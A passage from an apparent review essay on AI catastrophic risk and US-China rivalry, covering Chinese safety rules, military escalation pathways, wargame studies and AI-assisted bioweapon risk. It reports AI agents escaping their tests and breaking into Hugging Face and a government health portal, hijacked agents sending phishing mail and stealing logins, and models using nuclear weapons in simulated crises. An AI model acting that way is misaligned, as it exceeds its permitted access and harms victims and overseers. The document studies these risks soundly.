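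Drexel and Kelley suggest that the virus itself may have come from a laboratory accident. Remler notes that the FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA consider this the most likely origin, though the CIA has low confidence in that view. The analogy holds wherever the virus came from, because the delay did great harm.

A similar delay would matter a great deal if a laboratory in China lost control of a pathogen that AI had helped design. It would matter less if an AI agent from China were spreading across the internet, since companies abroad could see the attack themselves within hours. But they would still want help from the engineers who built the agent, and Beijing could stop them from talking.

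### Chinese safety rules and practice

In 2023, Drexel and Kelley dismissed much of China's AI legislation as a way to keep companies obedient and competitive. Drexel also told Webster that it was unclear how much influence Chinese writers on AI safety had. The official position has changed considerably since then. Sheehan found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (August 2024) that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, although geopolitical competition still shaped its concerns.

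In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the new version covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and included a way to grade risks. It also called for a national system of safety assessment. China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence pivotal, but they expect it to face substantial difficulties at home.

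Some of the rules are mandatory, including those that require developers to register public-facing AI products with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before release. Remler considers the whole system an instrument of political control, because the same rules require AI to "reflect socialist core values". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more hopeful and welcomes dialogue with Chinese developers who have signed a safety pledge, but cautions that the search for common ground should not hide how differently China views AI. The system can serve both political control and safety. A regulator that can block a chatbot for discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre can also block one that explains how to make nerve gas, if it checks for both.

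Chinese developers' safety practices appear much worse than the rules suggest. Remler found no technical paper on a Chinese model that mentioned testing for biological risks, although Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against them. He describes the developers' accounts of their security testing as cursory at best. This alone doesn't prove neglect, since companies may run tests they don't publish. But the collapse in refusal rates is direct evidence that safeguards failed and that the developers either missed the failure or released the models anyway. The Carnegie Endowment reports that a growing number of organizations in China evaluate AI safety, but that the science of measuring it is immature everywhere.

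Drexel's 2025 position fits this record better than his earlier one. In *Promethean Rivalry* he acknowledges the government's regulations and says the problem is China's safety culture, which he considers probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI. Culture is harder to measure than law, though, and the best evidence for his view comes from a few tests of how models behave.

### Why the incidents of 2026 came from American companies

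The agents that escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026, including those that broke into Hugging Face, all belonged to American companies. Nobody has publicly reported a comparable incident involving a Chinese developer. A reader of the 2023 essay would not have expected this, although Drexel and Kelley warned that the United States faced a high risk of damaging failures because it led in developing new capabilities.

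That warning may be the best explanation. An agent has to be very capable to break out of a test, and American companies have the most capable agents. If Chinese systems are 3 to 12 months behind, similar incidents could follow in China by the middle of 2027.

Differences in disclosure could also explain the record. American developers publish far more about their systems and let outsiders test them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese developers had four serious incidents in 2026 and that each had a one-in-five chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public is about 41 percent. With eight incidents, it is still about 17 percent. A clean public record is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese developers are safer.

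But secrecy is a better explanation for missing reports of small incidents than of large ones. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI. If a Chinese AI agent broke into a foreign company, that company could find the traces even if the developer admitted nothing. Investigators might still mistake the attack for ordinary Chinese hacking, because they couldn't easily tell whether a person had ordered it.

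The lack of reported AI accidents in China should not count as evidence that China is an outsized source of catastrophe risk. If reported accidents are taken as evidence of recklessness and the lack of them as evidence of a cover-up, no record could count against the claim. There is currently reasonable evidence that Chinese developers have weaker safeguards, but no public evidence that they have caused more serious accidents.

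The incidents are a bigger problem for the policy that Drexel drew from the argument. He suggested that spreading American AI might reduce catastrophic risk more than limited safety agreements with Beijing would. When it announced the report, CNAS (2025) warned that American caution was pushing developing countries toward China's "disaster-prone approach". This reasoning assumes that American systems are safer for the countries that adopt them. They may be, because better safeguards against misuse would help everyone, but an American agent that its developer can't contain also endangers its users.

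### From accidents to deliberate use: *Red Lines*

Daniel Remler's *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, is mostly about the dangers of Chinese AI that works, whereas Drexel and Kelley worried that it would fail. Remler worries that the Chinese Communist Party could use it against the United States or that cheap Chinese models could spread around the world. He leaves uncontrolled behavior largely to other researchers, since it may not be unique to Chinese systems.

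The two concerns can call for opposite responses. If Chinese engineers made a military targeting system more reliable, an accidental strike would be less likely, which Drexel and Kelley should welcome. For Remler, the same improvement would make the Chinese military more dangerous.

Remler assesses systems from seven developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. (His executive summary lists Baidu instead of ByteDance.) He sorts the risks into three domains. The kinetic domain covers military force, cyberattacks and biological weapons; the cognitive domain covers censorship, propaganda and espionage; and the economic-technological domain covers industrial power and other countries' dependence on Chinese technology. In each domain, he separates direct use by the state from the effects of worldwide adoption.

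His evidence comes from public benchmarks, developers' documents, threat reports and known uses. Some of the most useful tests come from CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded malware and stole login details. This would endanger an American company that used such an agent even if nobody in Beijing knew about it.

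CAISI also asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how far the answers reflected Party talking points. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3 percent, and an updated version released four months later scored 25.7 percent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. The test used copies of the Chinese models that ran outside China, so the bias was in the models themselves. Remler concludes that ideological alignment is deepening with every new model, but the results are too limited to support this. They include two versions of one DeepSeek model and single scores for a Moonshot model (about 25 percent) and an Alibaba model (14 percent).

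Other evidence is thinner. Remler writes that leading Chinese models solve about half the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, but later cites those scores as a sign that they can handle roughly three-quarters. He acknowledges that his findings will date quickly. Many of his figures are for DeepSeek-R1, and newer Chinese models were out by the summer of 2026, including Kimi K3, which Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* lists among the main AI news of the time. He also says China keeps up largely through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation doesn't fully explain the progress, so a crackdown on it might slow Chinese developers less than Remler hopes.

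His central argument holds despite these problems. He wants officials to measure what Chinese AI can do in absolute terms, because a Chinese system that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is a threat even if an American system is better at it. This also avoids a difficulty in the earlier argument, since Remler doesn't have to show that China is more dangerous than anyone else. He also complains that the Western focus on American systems has exaggerated the threat they pose. That complaint is less convincing now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month after he published it.

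### Critics of the race framing

Some critics think the idea of a race with China is part of the danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition is already leading developers to cut corners, and that this could cause catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. His warning applies Drexel and Kelley's premise about haste to both countries. Drexel answers in *Promethean Rivalry* that the race is already underway and no better alternative is feasible. He also thinks near-equality with an uncooperative China would cause a race to the bottom, so the United States should get as far ahead as it can.

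Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used China to argue against regulation and for military contracts. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. The article also presents evidence that the story of a race misrepresents China's priorities. Judging from their recommendations, CNAS researchers would probably reply that a claim can be useful to a company and still be true, and that they have called for more government testing of AI, which a company trying to avoid oversight would be unlikely to want. Both sides have received money from Coefficient Giving, which supported *Red Lines* and is Transformer's main funder.

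The disagreement matters most for cooperation. Remler describes people who favor working with Beijing on shared AI risks as "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses the idea of safety. Drexel is less absolute, rating the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks as medium-low, the highest rating he gives any of the four areas in his report. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on catastrophic AI risks.

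If concealment makes an accident in China so dangerous, an agreement to report AI accidents would address the problem directly. Drexel told Webster that China probably wouldn't follow international AI norms without solid verification. He and Kelley proposed that the United States monitor advanced AI labs abroad and plan for accidents that spread across borders, as it has already done with Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations.

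## Accidental war and nuclear escalation

Three CNAS reports describe how AI might lead two militaries into an accidental war, even if both are careful. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, covers militaries in general. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), by Stokes and Sullivan, focuses on the United States and China. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), by Stokes and three coauthors, adds Russia and nuclear weapons. All three consist mostly of causal pathways and focus on inadvertent escalation, though in some pathways a government goes to war on purpose because AI has made fighting look safer than waiting.

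### War at machine speed

A fleet whose software picks targets in seconds has an advantage over one that waits for an officer's approval. The slower fleet's commanders must automate too or expect to lose. Horowitz and Scharre argue that if both sides keep automating, combat could eventually move faster than people can follow, and commanders would have given up control they wanted to keep. Chinese writers have called this point a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

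In every war, soldiers sometimes fire on their own side or hit civilians, and officers usually have some time to find out what happened before they respond. With automated weapons acting at machine speed, one mistake could lead to retaliation and counter-retaliation before anyone had investigated the first shot. Automated traders reacted to one another similarly in the 2010 flash crash. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but nobody has the authority to halt both sides of a battle.

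Horowitz and Scharre think the same race could develop even over software that only advises commanders, since an officer who stops to question each recommendation acts more slowly than an enemy who doesn't. Officials could also make such a war more likely just by expecting it, because a government that thinks its rivals have handed control to machines will want to do the same.

The doubtful step is commanders letting machines make decisions with serious political consequences. Speed is vital against an incoming missile, and navies have used automatic defenses for decades, but it matters much less in deciding whether to sink a ship that has not moved for a week. A military could therefore automate its defenses and still have people decide whether to attack. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre themselves called fears of an "AI arms race" overblown and military spending on AI modest.

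Autonomous weapons could also make a war harder to end. Militaries want drones that keep operating when an enemy jams their radio links, but jamming could also prevent operators from calling the drones off after a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after negotiators had signed a peace treaty but before the news reached them. Designers could reduce this danger by making a drone's orders expire after a few hours unless someone renews them.

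### Accidents, signals and false alarms

Militaries in a race also have reasons to skip tests, and Horowitz and Scharre think the pressure to do so is greatest just before and during a war. Some systems would be hard to test even without this pressure, because machine learning usually needs many examples and there are very few examples of events such as a nuclear attack.

A system that passes all its tests can still do something its commander would not have wanted. A ship's captain can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war." The AI of 2021 could not, so its designers had to decide in advance how it would act in every situation, including those they had not foreseen. Today's language models handle vague instructions much better, so this argument is weaker for weapons that use them. But a model could interpret both parts of that order correctly and still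 weigh them differently from the admiral who issued it, and the admiral might not find out until fighting had begun.

If a drone fires on a ship, the ship's government has to work out whether enemy leaders ordered the attack or the software made a mistake. Human crews sometimes exceed their orders too, but a drone may fire without anyone intending it. Lawfare argues that it is easier to lie about a technology that leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. A government could pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction, or truthfully report a malfunction and not be believed by its rival.

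Past incidents with drones are fairly reassuring. China seized a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016, and Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in 2019, but neither incident led to war. After the shootdown, President Trump called off a strike on Iran, saying that the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Leaders can more easily choose not to retaliate when they lose a drone than when a crew is killed. But they may also send drones where they would never risk a crew, so incidents could become more common even if each one is less dangerous.

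AI can search far more data for signs of an attack than people can, but Horowitz and Scharre urge caution because these systems often do badly in new situations and operators tend to trust them too much. False alarms are also harder to dismiss in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. A hypothetical warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, an alarm has about a 9 percent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack has risen to one in 1,000, that figure rises to about 91 percent.

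An officer would therefore be right to doubt the alarm in peacetime and take it seriously in the crisis, although about one in eleven crisis alarms would still be false. AI would make this situation safer if it reduced the number of false alarms, but more dangerous if it left the officer less time to check or if the same fault affected the other sensors used for checking.

### Five pathways between Washington and Beijing

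The five pathways in the 2023 report lead to what Stokes and Sullivan call "strategic risks", meaning increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a congressional commission, explained how they might work:

- **The military balance.** AI improves maintenance, logistics, training and some weapons. Together these gains tip the balance in China's favor.
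- **Decisions and information.** Leaders have less time to decide, receive bad information from AI tools, or become targets of large-scale information operations.
- **Uncrewed autonomous systems.** Leaders use drones more freely than crewed ships or aircraft, the other side sees a drone's action as a provocation, or a drone malfunctions.
- **Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.** AI finds patterns in huge amounts of sensor data and makes new kinds of surveillance possible, for example by balloon, in areas with few agreed rules.
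- **Command, control and communications.** AI helps each military coordinate its own forces and disrupt the enemy's.

Stokes thought that a shift in the military balance was perhaps the most likely source of risk, though it would be difficult to measure and would have causes besides AI. In this scenario, Beijing would start a war deliberately. The risk depends partly on who gains more from AI, because the same improvements in American forces could deter an attack. But Chinese leaders might still start a war they would lose if their own simulations had led them to believe they would win.

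The communications pathway is more likely to end in a war that neither side planned. Chinese strategists see the networks that connect American forces as a weakness, and Stokes describes a Chinese concept of attacking satellites, data links and supply systems instead of fighting ship against ship. AI would help the Chinese military find the weak points quickly. In a crisis, American commanders might therefore expect to lose contact with their forces in the opening minutes, which would give them a reason to strike while they could still give orders. Chinese commanders, who could expect similar attacks on their own networks, would have the same reason. Strategists call this "use or lose" pressure, and it can affect two governments that would both prefer to wait.

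In early 2024 there was little public evidence of how much AI the Chinese military used. Stokes found that none of its lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy based on AI. He also expected Chinese leaders to hesitate before using AI for strategic decisions, since the technology was immature and the Communist Party insists on political control, especially over nuclear weapons. This suggests that the most alarming pathways were still some way off. But software is harder to see in satellite images than a new missile, so foreign analysts could miss a change.

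### An illustration in the Taiwan Strait

In a hypothetical case that combines several of these pathways, an American and a Chinese patrol boat, both armed and uncrewed, meet in the Taiwan Strait during a week of Chinese military exercises. Brookings divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into initiation, action, effect and response, and says it can start with either a technical failure or a government's decision. This case starts with both, because the two governments send the boats and jamming then cuts the boats' radio links.

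| What happens | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|
| Both navies send boats to patrol the same waters. | Commanders can keep the boats apart or require an officer's approval before they fire. |
| Jamming cuts both radio links. | Nobody can reach the boats, but their designers could have programmed them to withdraw when they lose contact. |
| The Chinese boat tries to block the American one, which holds its course. They collide. The Chinese boat's software classifies the collision as an attack, and the boat fires and sinks the other. | Probably nobody, because it takes less than a minute. |
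| An American destroyer approaches. Its software rates the nearby Chinese warships as likely to attack. | The destroyer's captain can move away or wait for other evidence. Senior officers on both sides can call each other. |
| The captain fires first and kills Chinese sailors. | National leaders can order their forces to stop and agree to an investigation. |
| China prepares to attack American satellites, and US commanders ask to strike first. | Both presidents can refuse to attack and speak to each other. |

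No one can intervene between the loss of contact and the sinking. After that, a person has to choose each further step toward war, so an accidental naval clash is much easier to imagine than an accidental war. The sinking kills nobody, and both governments could blame the software.

The captain's decision is the most dangerous because it could cause deaths, which would make it much harder for either government to back down. He may have only a few minutes to decide, and his software has predicted an attack. If he trusts that prediction too readily, he could start a battle over a collision between two machines. Prevention is easiest before the boats leave port, when commanders can still bar them from firing without approval and program them to withdraw if they lose contact.

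CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warned that using increasingly autonomous boats for military deception could be destabilizing in the South China Sea. If the American boat had been imitating a larger warship, Chinese officers would have had more reason to think an attack was beginning. Boats that choose their own targets are probably years away. In January 2025 the Belfer Center estimated that the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defense needed at least five more years.

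### How a crisis could become nuclear

In *Averting AI Armageddon*, Stokes and his coauthors argue that China's growing arsenal has replaced a nuclear order led by Washington and Moscow with a more volatile one among three powers. They examine three ways AI could affect this new order. States could use AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems they use to detect attacks and order their own. AI could change the nuclear balance itself. It could also increase entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear systems are so closely connected that fighting over one threatens the other.

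The danger to the nuclear balance comes mainly from threats to survivability, a force's ability to avoid being found and destroyed. China puts some of its nuclear missiles on trucks and submarines so that enough would survive an attack for it to retaliate. AI could track these missiles by combining data from many sensors. If Chinese leaders feared that American forces could find most of them, they might build more, spread them out in a crisis, or prepare to launch as soon as they had warning of an attack. Launching on warning would leave very little time to discover that the warning was false.

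In 2024 Stokes described such tracking as theoretical but possibly feasible in the medium term. Chinese experts were already worried that American AI could undermine their deterrent, and he listed this worry among the possible reasons for China's nuclear buildup. So the pathway can begin before the technology works. Washington could not easily ease the worry by denying that it had the technology, because a country that could find the missiles would also have good reason to deny it.

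A successful first strike would still be extremely difficult. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of 20 missile trucks, and those chances were independent, at least one truck would survive about 64 percent of the time. One surviving missile could destroy a city. No sensible leader would take that risk in peacetime, but a leader who was convinced that the other side was about to launch might, because he would expect to face all 20 missiles if he waited.

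*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident a country is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. If that is right, the United States could make its own position worse by getting better at finding Chinese missiles, because Beijing might respond by giving computers more control over its forces. AI could also make missiles easier to hide, for example by producing better decoys, and then both countries would have less reason to rush.

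The clash in the Taiwan Strait could become nuclear because of entanglement, in which the same systems support both conventional and nuclear forces. For example, the satellites China prepares to attack might carry orders to American destroyers and also help warn of nuclear missiles. Chinese officers might see the attack as a way to win a naval battle, while officials in Washington might fear that it was meant to blind them before a nuclear strike. Stokes and his coauthors recommend investing in AI to make cyber and space systems more resilient, which would give an enemy less reason to attack them. That seems a useful precaution however AI develops, since entanglement would be dangerous even without it.

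In their account, the danger of a particular use of AI depends on the role of people, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favors attack or defense. A program that sorts satellite images for analysts who also have radar data poses little danger by itself. The same program would be much more dangerous as a country's only source of warning, even if an officer still had to approve a launch.

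Keeping people in control can also have drawbacks. Horowitz and Scharre explain that a government might want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills its leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly had a partly automatic one called Perimeter. Leaders who know that retaliation is certain have less reason to launch on an unclear warning, so banning such systems could make some governments quicker to fire. But a fault in the system could start the war it was meant to deter. Submarines that are hard to find can give a country much of the same reassurance without that risk.

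### Confidence-building measures

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for their ships in the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Horowitz and Scharre used such measures as models for AI. They offered their proposals as ideas for further study and did not advocate any particular one:

- talks between academics, talks between militaries, and a code of conduct for military AI
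- public commitments to testing, shared testing standards, and joint civilian research on AI safety
- an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near another country's forces
- markings that show how autonomous a system is, and areas where such systems may not go
- human control over every decision to launch nuclear weapons, and a ban on uncrewed bombers and submarines that carry them

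The agreement on behavior looks the most useful for the Taiwan Strait, because a country can see whether another's drone keeps its distance even though it can't inspect the drone's code. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that autonomous systems could have a "shoot-second posture", meaning they would fire only if fired on first. With that posture, the Chinese boat in the illustration would not have fired because of a collision alone.

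Countries keep such rules only if doing so is worthwhile. Before the First World War, the law required a warship to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. Submarines could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A shoot-second rule could fail for the same reason if the first shot usually decided the fight. It is more likely to last for cheap patrol boats, which a navy can accept losing, than for the ships they protect.

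If American experts taught their Chinese counterparts how to test military AI, they would reduce the risk of Chinese weapons starting a war by accident, but they would also make those weapons more reliable in a war. Horowitz and Scharre would share general procedures but not technical details. This would help China's military less, but it would also do less to prevent accidents, because tests often depend on those details.

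Earlier measures have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents at sea and in the air continued. China and India had agreed on rules for their disputed border, yet their troops fought there in 2020. Both sides generally avoided firearms, though, and Horowitz and Scharre think the norms behind the rules probably reduced deaths. This suggests that agreements on AI could make a clash less deadly even if they did not prevent it.

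The later reports focus more on competition. The 2023 report recommends negotiating such measures with China, but also slowing China's military AI and keeping American forces "on the cutting edge". Combining negotiation with competition makes sense if American strength deters a war, but each increase in the speed of American forces also gives Chinese commanders a reason to automate. The report does not quantify either effect. Stokes suggested that early talks cover which military uses of AI are most dangerous, how each country tests its systems, and human control over nuclear weapons, but advised keeping expectations modest.

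### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. A year later, in Lima, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was close to one of the proposals of 2021, though without any means of verification. It also covered only the final decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would not have violated it.

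The statement was still worth making. As Horowitz and Scharre had pointed out, most countries would accept such a commitment only if it matched what they already did, so a country that cheated would put the others at little disadvantage. But for the same reason, the commitment probably changed little in practice.

Donald Trump and Xi went further in September 2026, when their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI". Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according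 to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not give a starting date or specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), reported a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

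In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent that gained unauthorized access to computers in either country. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Australia had said that one of them had breached a government health data portal. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital as an example of what the channel might cover.

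These examples differ from a collision between patrol boats. A company that loses control of an agent may welcome its government warning others, but a navy that has just sunk a foreign vessel has secrets to protect and may not yet know what its own boat did. The channel could still help if both governments agreed in advance to use it for military systems, or if their armed forces already had a working line of communication.

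A call during a crisis also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. In a discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support, but he thought talking could help both governments understand the risks. Officials who have met regularly may also be more willing to answer a call in a crisis.

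### Testing escalation in wargames

The CNAS reports give reasons to expect AI to make a crisis worse, but they do not measure whether it would. Horowitz and Scharre noted that AI agents in computer games and simulated dogfights had shown superhuman aggressiveness or taken greater risks than people would. Researchers have since put language models in charge of simulated countries.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared how 107 national security experts and OpenAI's models, in separate simulations, responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but differed considerably in particular actions and in how much violence they thought their instructions allowed. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious weakness in a tool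 for predicting adversaries, because adversaries differ from one another. A later version included 214 experts.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models by having them run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models.

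Research in 2025 showed that the results depend heavily on the model and its instructions. In a study with 400 crisis scenarios, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen2 72B gave more escalatory advice than OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the design with the imaginary countries and substantially reduced escalation with two changes that required no technical skill. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. Their result is encouraging for a military that sets up its systems carefully, but it also means a careless setup could make the same model much more dangerous.

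*AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

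Payne's experiment is strong evidence that better models will not automatically be more cautious, but weaker evidence of how often AI would cause a nuclear war. Players in a game can use nuclear weapons without killing anyone, and a model may treat the crisis as a contest it is supposed to win. Without human players for comparison, it is also hard to tell how much of the 95 percent figure came from the models and how much from the rules of the game.

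The deadline result is the most relevant to the CNAS reports, because shorter decision times are central to the pathways they describe. But the models made the decisions in Payne's games, while the reports mostly describe people acting on information from machines. A closer test would put experienced officers in the destroyer captain's position, give some of them a faulty AI warning and a few minutes to decide, and count how many fired.

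## AI-assisted biological weapons

Two months after their primer, Drexel and Withers published *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (CNAS, 2024), which applied the primer's four dimensions to biological hazards. They wanted to judge whether some alarming public warnings were justified. In July 2023, for example, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a congressional hearing that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people capable of a large-scale biological attack. Drexel and Withers concluded that AI's effect on biological risks had so far been marginal, though in theory it could become very large. They declined to forecast exactly how and when the danger would develop, calling such a forecast "a fool's errand".

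Much of the danger exists without AI. Well-intentioned scientists cause accidents, and the number of high-risk laboratories keeps growing. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program. Terrorists and lone attackers have repeatedly tried to use biological weapons, with limited success because the weapons are hard to make and use.

Experts disagree about how hard it still is to carry out a biological attack. Some think outsiders badly underestimate the practical difficulties of making, storing and spreading an agent, and note that decades of warnings have not been followed by a major attack. Others point to experiments in which researchers seem to have built powerful viruses quite easily. A chatbot would help an attacker a great deal if the main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, but much less if it is a lack of practical skill.

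### Novices, experts and states

Drexel and Withers were most worried about terrorists and other nonstate attackers who use a chatbot to make up for missing expertise. They were particularly concerned about chatbots' budding ability to troubleshoot. A beginner whose experiment fails often can't tell why, and a chatbot that can suggest what went wrong lets the beginner try again sooner. They cited studies by OpenAI, RAND, Anthropic and others as signs that general-purpose models might soon speed up such an attacker's work, although the help was still marginal. The attacker would also need materials, practical skill, and a way to produce and spread the agent, and a chatbot can help less with these.

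Trained biologists have less need of a chatbot's advice and might gain more from biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data such as protein sequences. These could help with a different problem, working out how to change a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or kills more people. The biologists would still have to build and test whatever the tool proposed. CNAS considered this danger speculative because scientists would first have to solve several technical problems that might have no solution. MITRE's *Informing Threat Awareness Nexus Artificial Intelligence Biotechnology* (2024) similarly concludes that creating an enhanced or novel agent was still very difficult and that few organizations could do it.

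States can already hire scientists and build laboratories, but according to CNAS they avoid biological weapons mainly because the weapons are imprecise and could infect their own soldiers and citizens. AI would reduce this risk if it helped scientists aim an agent at particular genetic groups or regions, or at another country's food supply. This would affect a government's willingness to use biological weapons more than its ability to make them. Drexel and Withers thought states were unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks in the near term, and that precise targeting might never be possible. Even if it were, a government would have to trust that the weapon would spare its own people and that the victim would not trace the attack and retaliate.

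More precise biological weapons would appeal to different attackers than deadlier ones would. Most governments would have little use for a more contagious virus, since it would be harder to keep out of their own countries. An apocalyptic group might want one because it would be harder to contain.

Drexel and Withers also considered accidents. An AI system might encourage researchers to pursue a promising medicine with unexpected harmful side effects, and an automated laboratory could fail as other complex automated systems do. They thought competition made serious accidents more likely, particularly in China.

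### The four capabilities to watch

Instead of making a forecast, CNAS listed four areas of progress for governments to monitor:

- how well general-purpose AI models can give instructions for advanced biological experiments
- how far laboratory automation and cloud labs, which run experiments for customers, reduce the need for practical skill
- research on why some people's genes make them more susceptible to infectious diseases
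- research on the precise engineering of viruses

The instructions AI models give have improved the most. By early 2026 the best models were outperforming experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Atlantic Council, July 2026) reports that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen, a much stronger claim than CNAS made two years earlier.

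The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests that AI may not transform the risk, but could make tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, less of a barrier as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardized. Cloud labs could have a similar effect, because they run experiments for customers who may lack the skill to do so themselves. In 2024 most of these labs screened orders for malicious activity, but some did not. Screening is also incomplete among companies that make DNA to order. The Belfer Center notes that US frameworks have improved screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private provider, so an attacker could look for a company with weak checks.

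Research on genetic susceptibility could show doctors which patients most need protection, but its use in a targeted weapon still looks remote. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reports that biological AI models have a limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. A tool that can't do this reliably for people in general is unlikely to predict how the effects would differ between two populations.

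Virus engineering is closer to feasible, but it also faces limits. The National Academies' *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, summarizing a 2025 review, found that scientists lacked the knowledge and data to train AI to design viruses with specific dangerous characteristics. The Atlantic Council wrote in 2026 that design tools could create new proteins and predict how genetic changes would affect an organism. But designing a virus is much harder than designing a protein, because a virus has to do many things at once to spread through a population.

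### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most early studies of chatbots and biological weapons asked people to write plans or search for information, so they could not show whether a better plan led to better laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

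The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received only safety training and a short course on using language models. They attempted five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The language models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests were switched off. The judges did not know which group a participant belonged to.

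The researchers chose in advance to use completion of the three central tasks as their main measure. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The trial therefore did not show that AI made any difference to completing the sequence.

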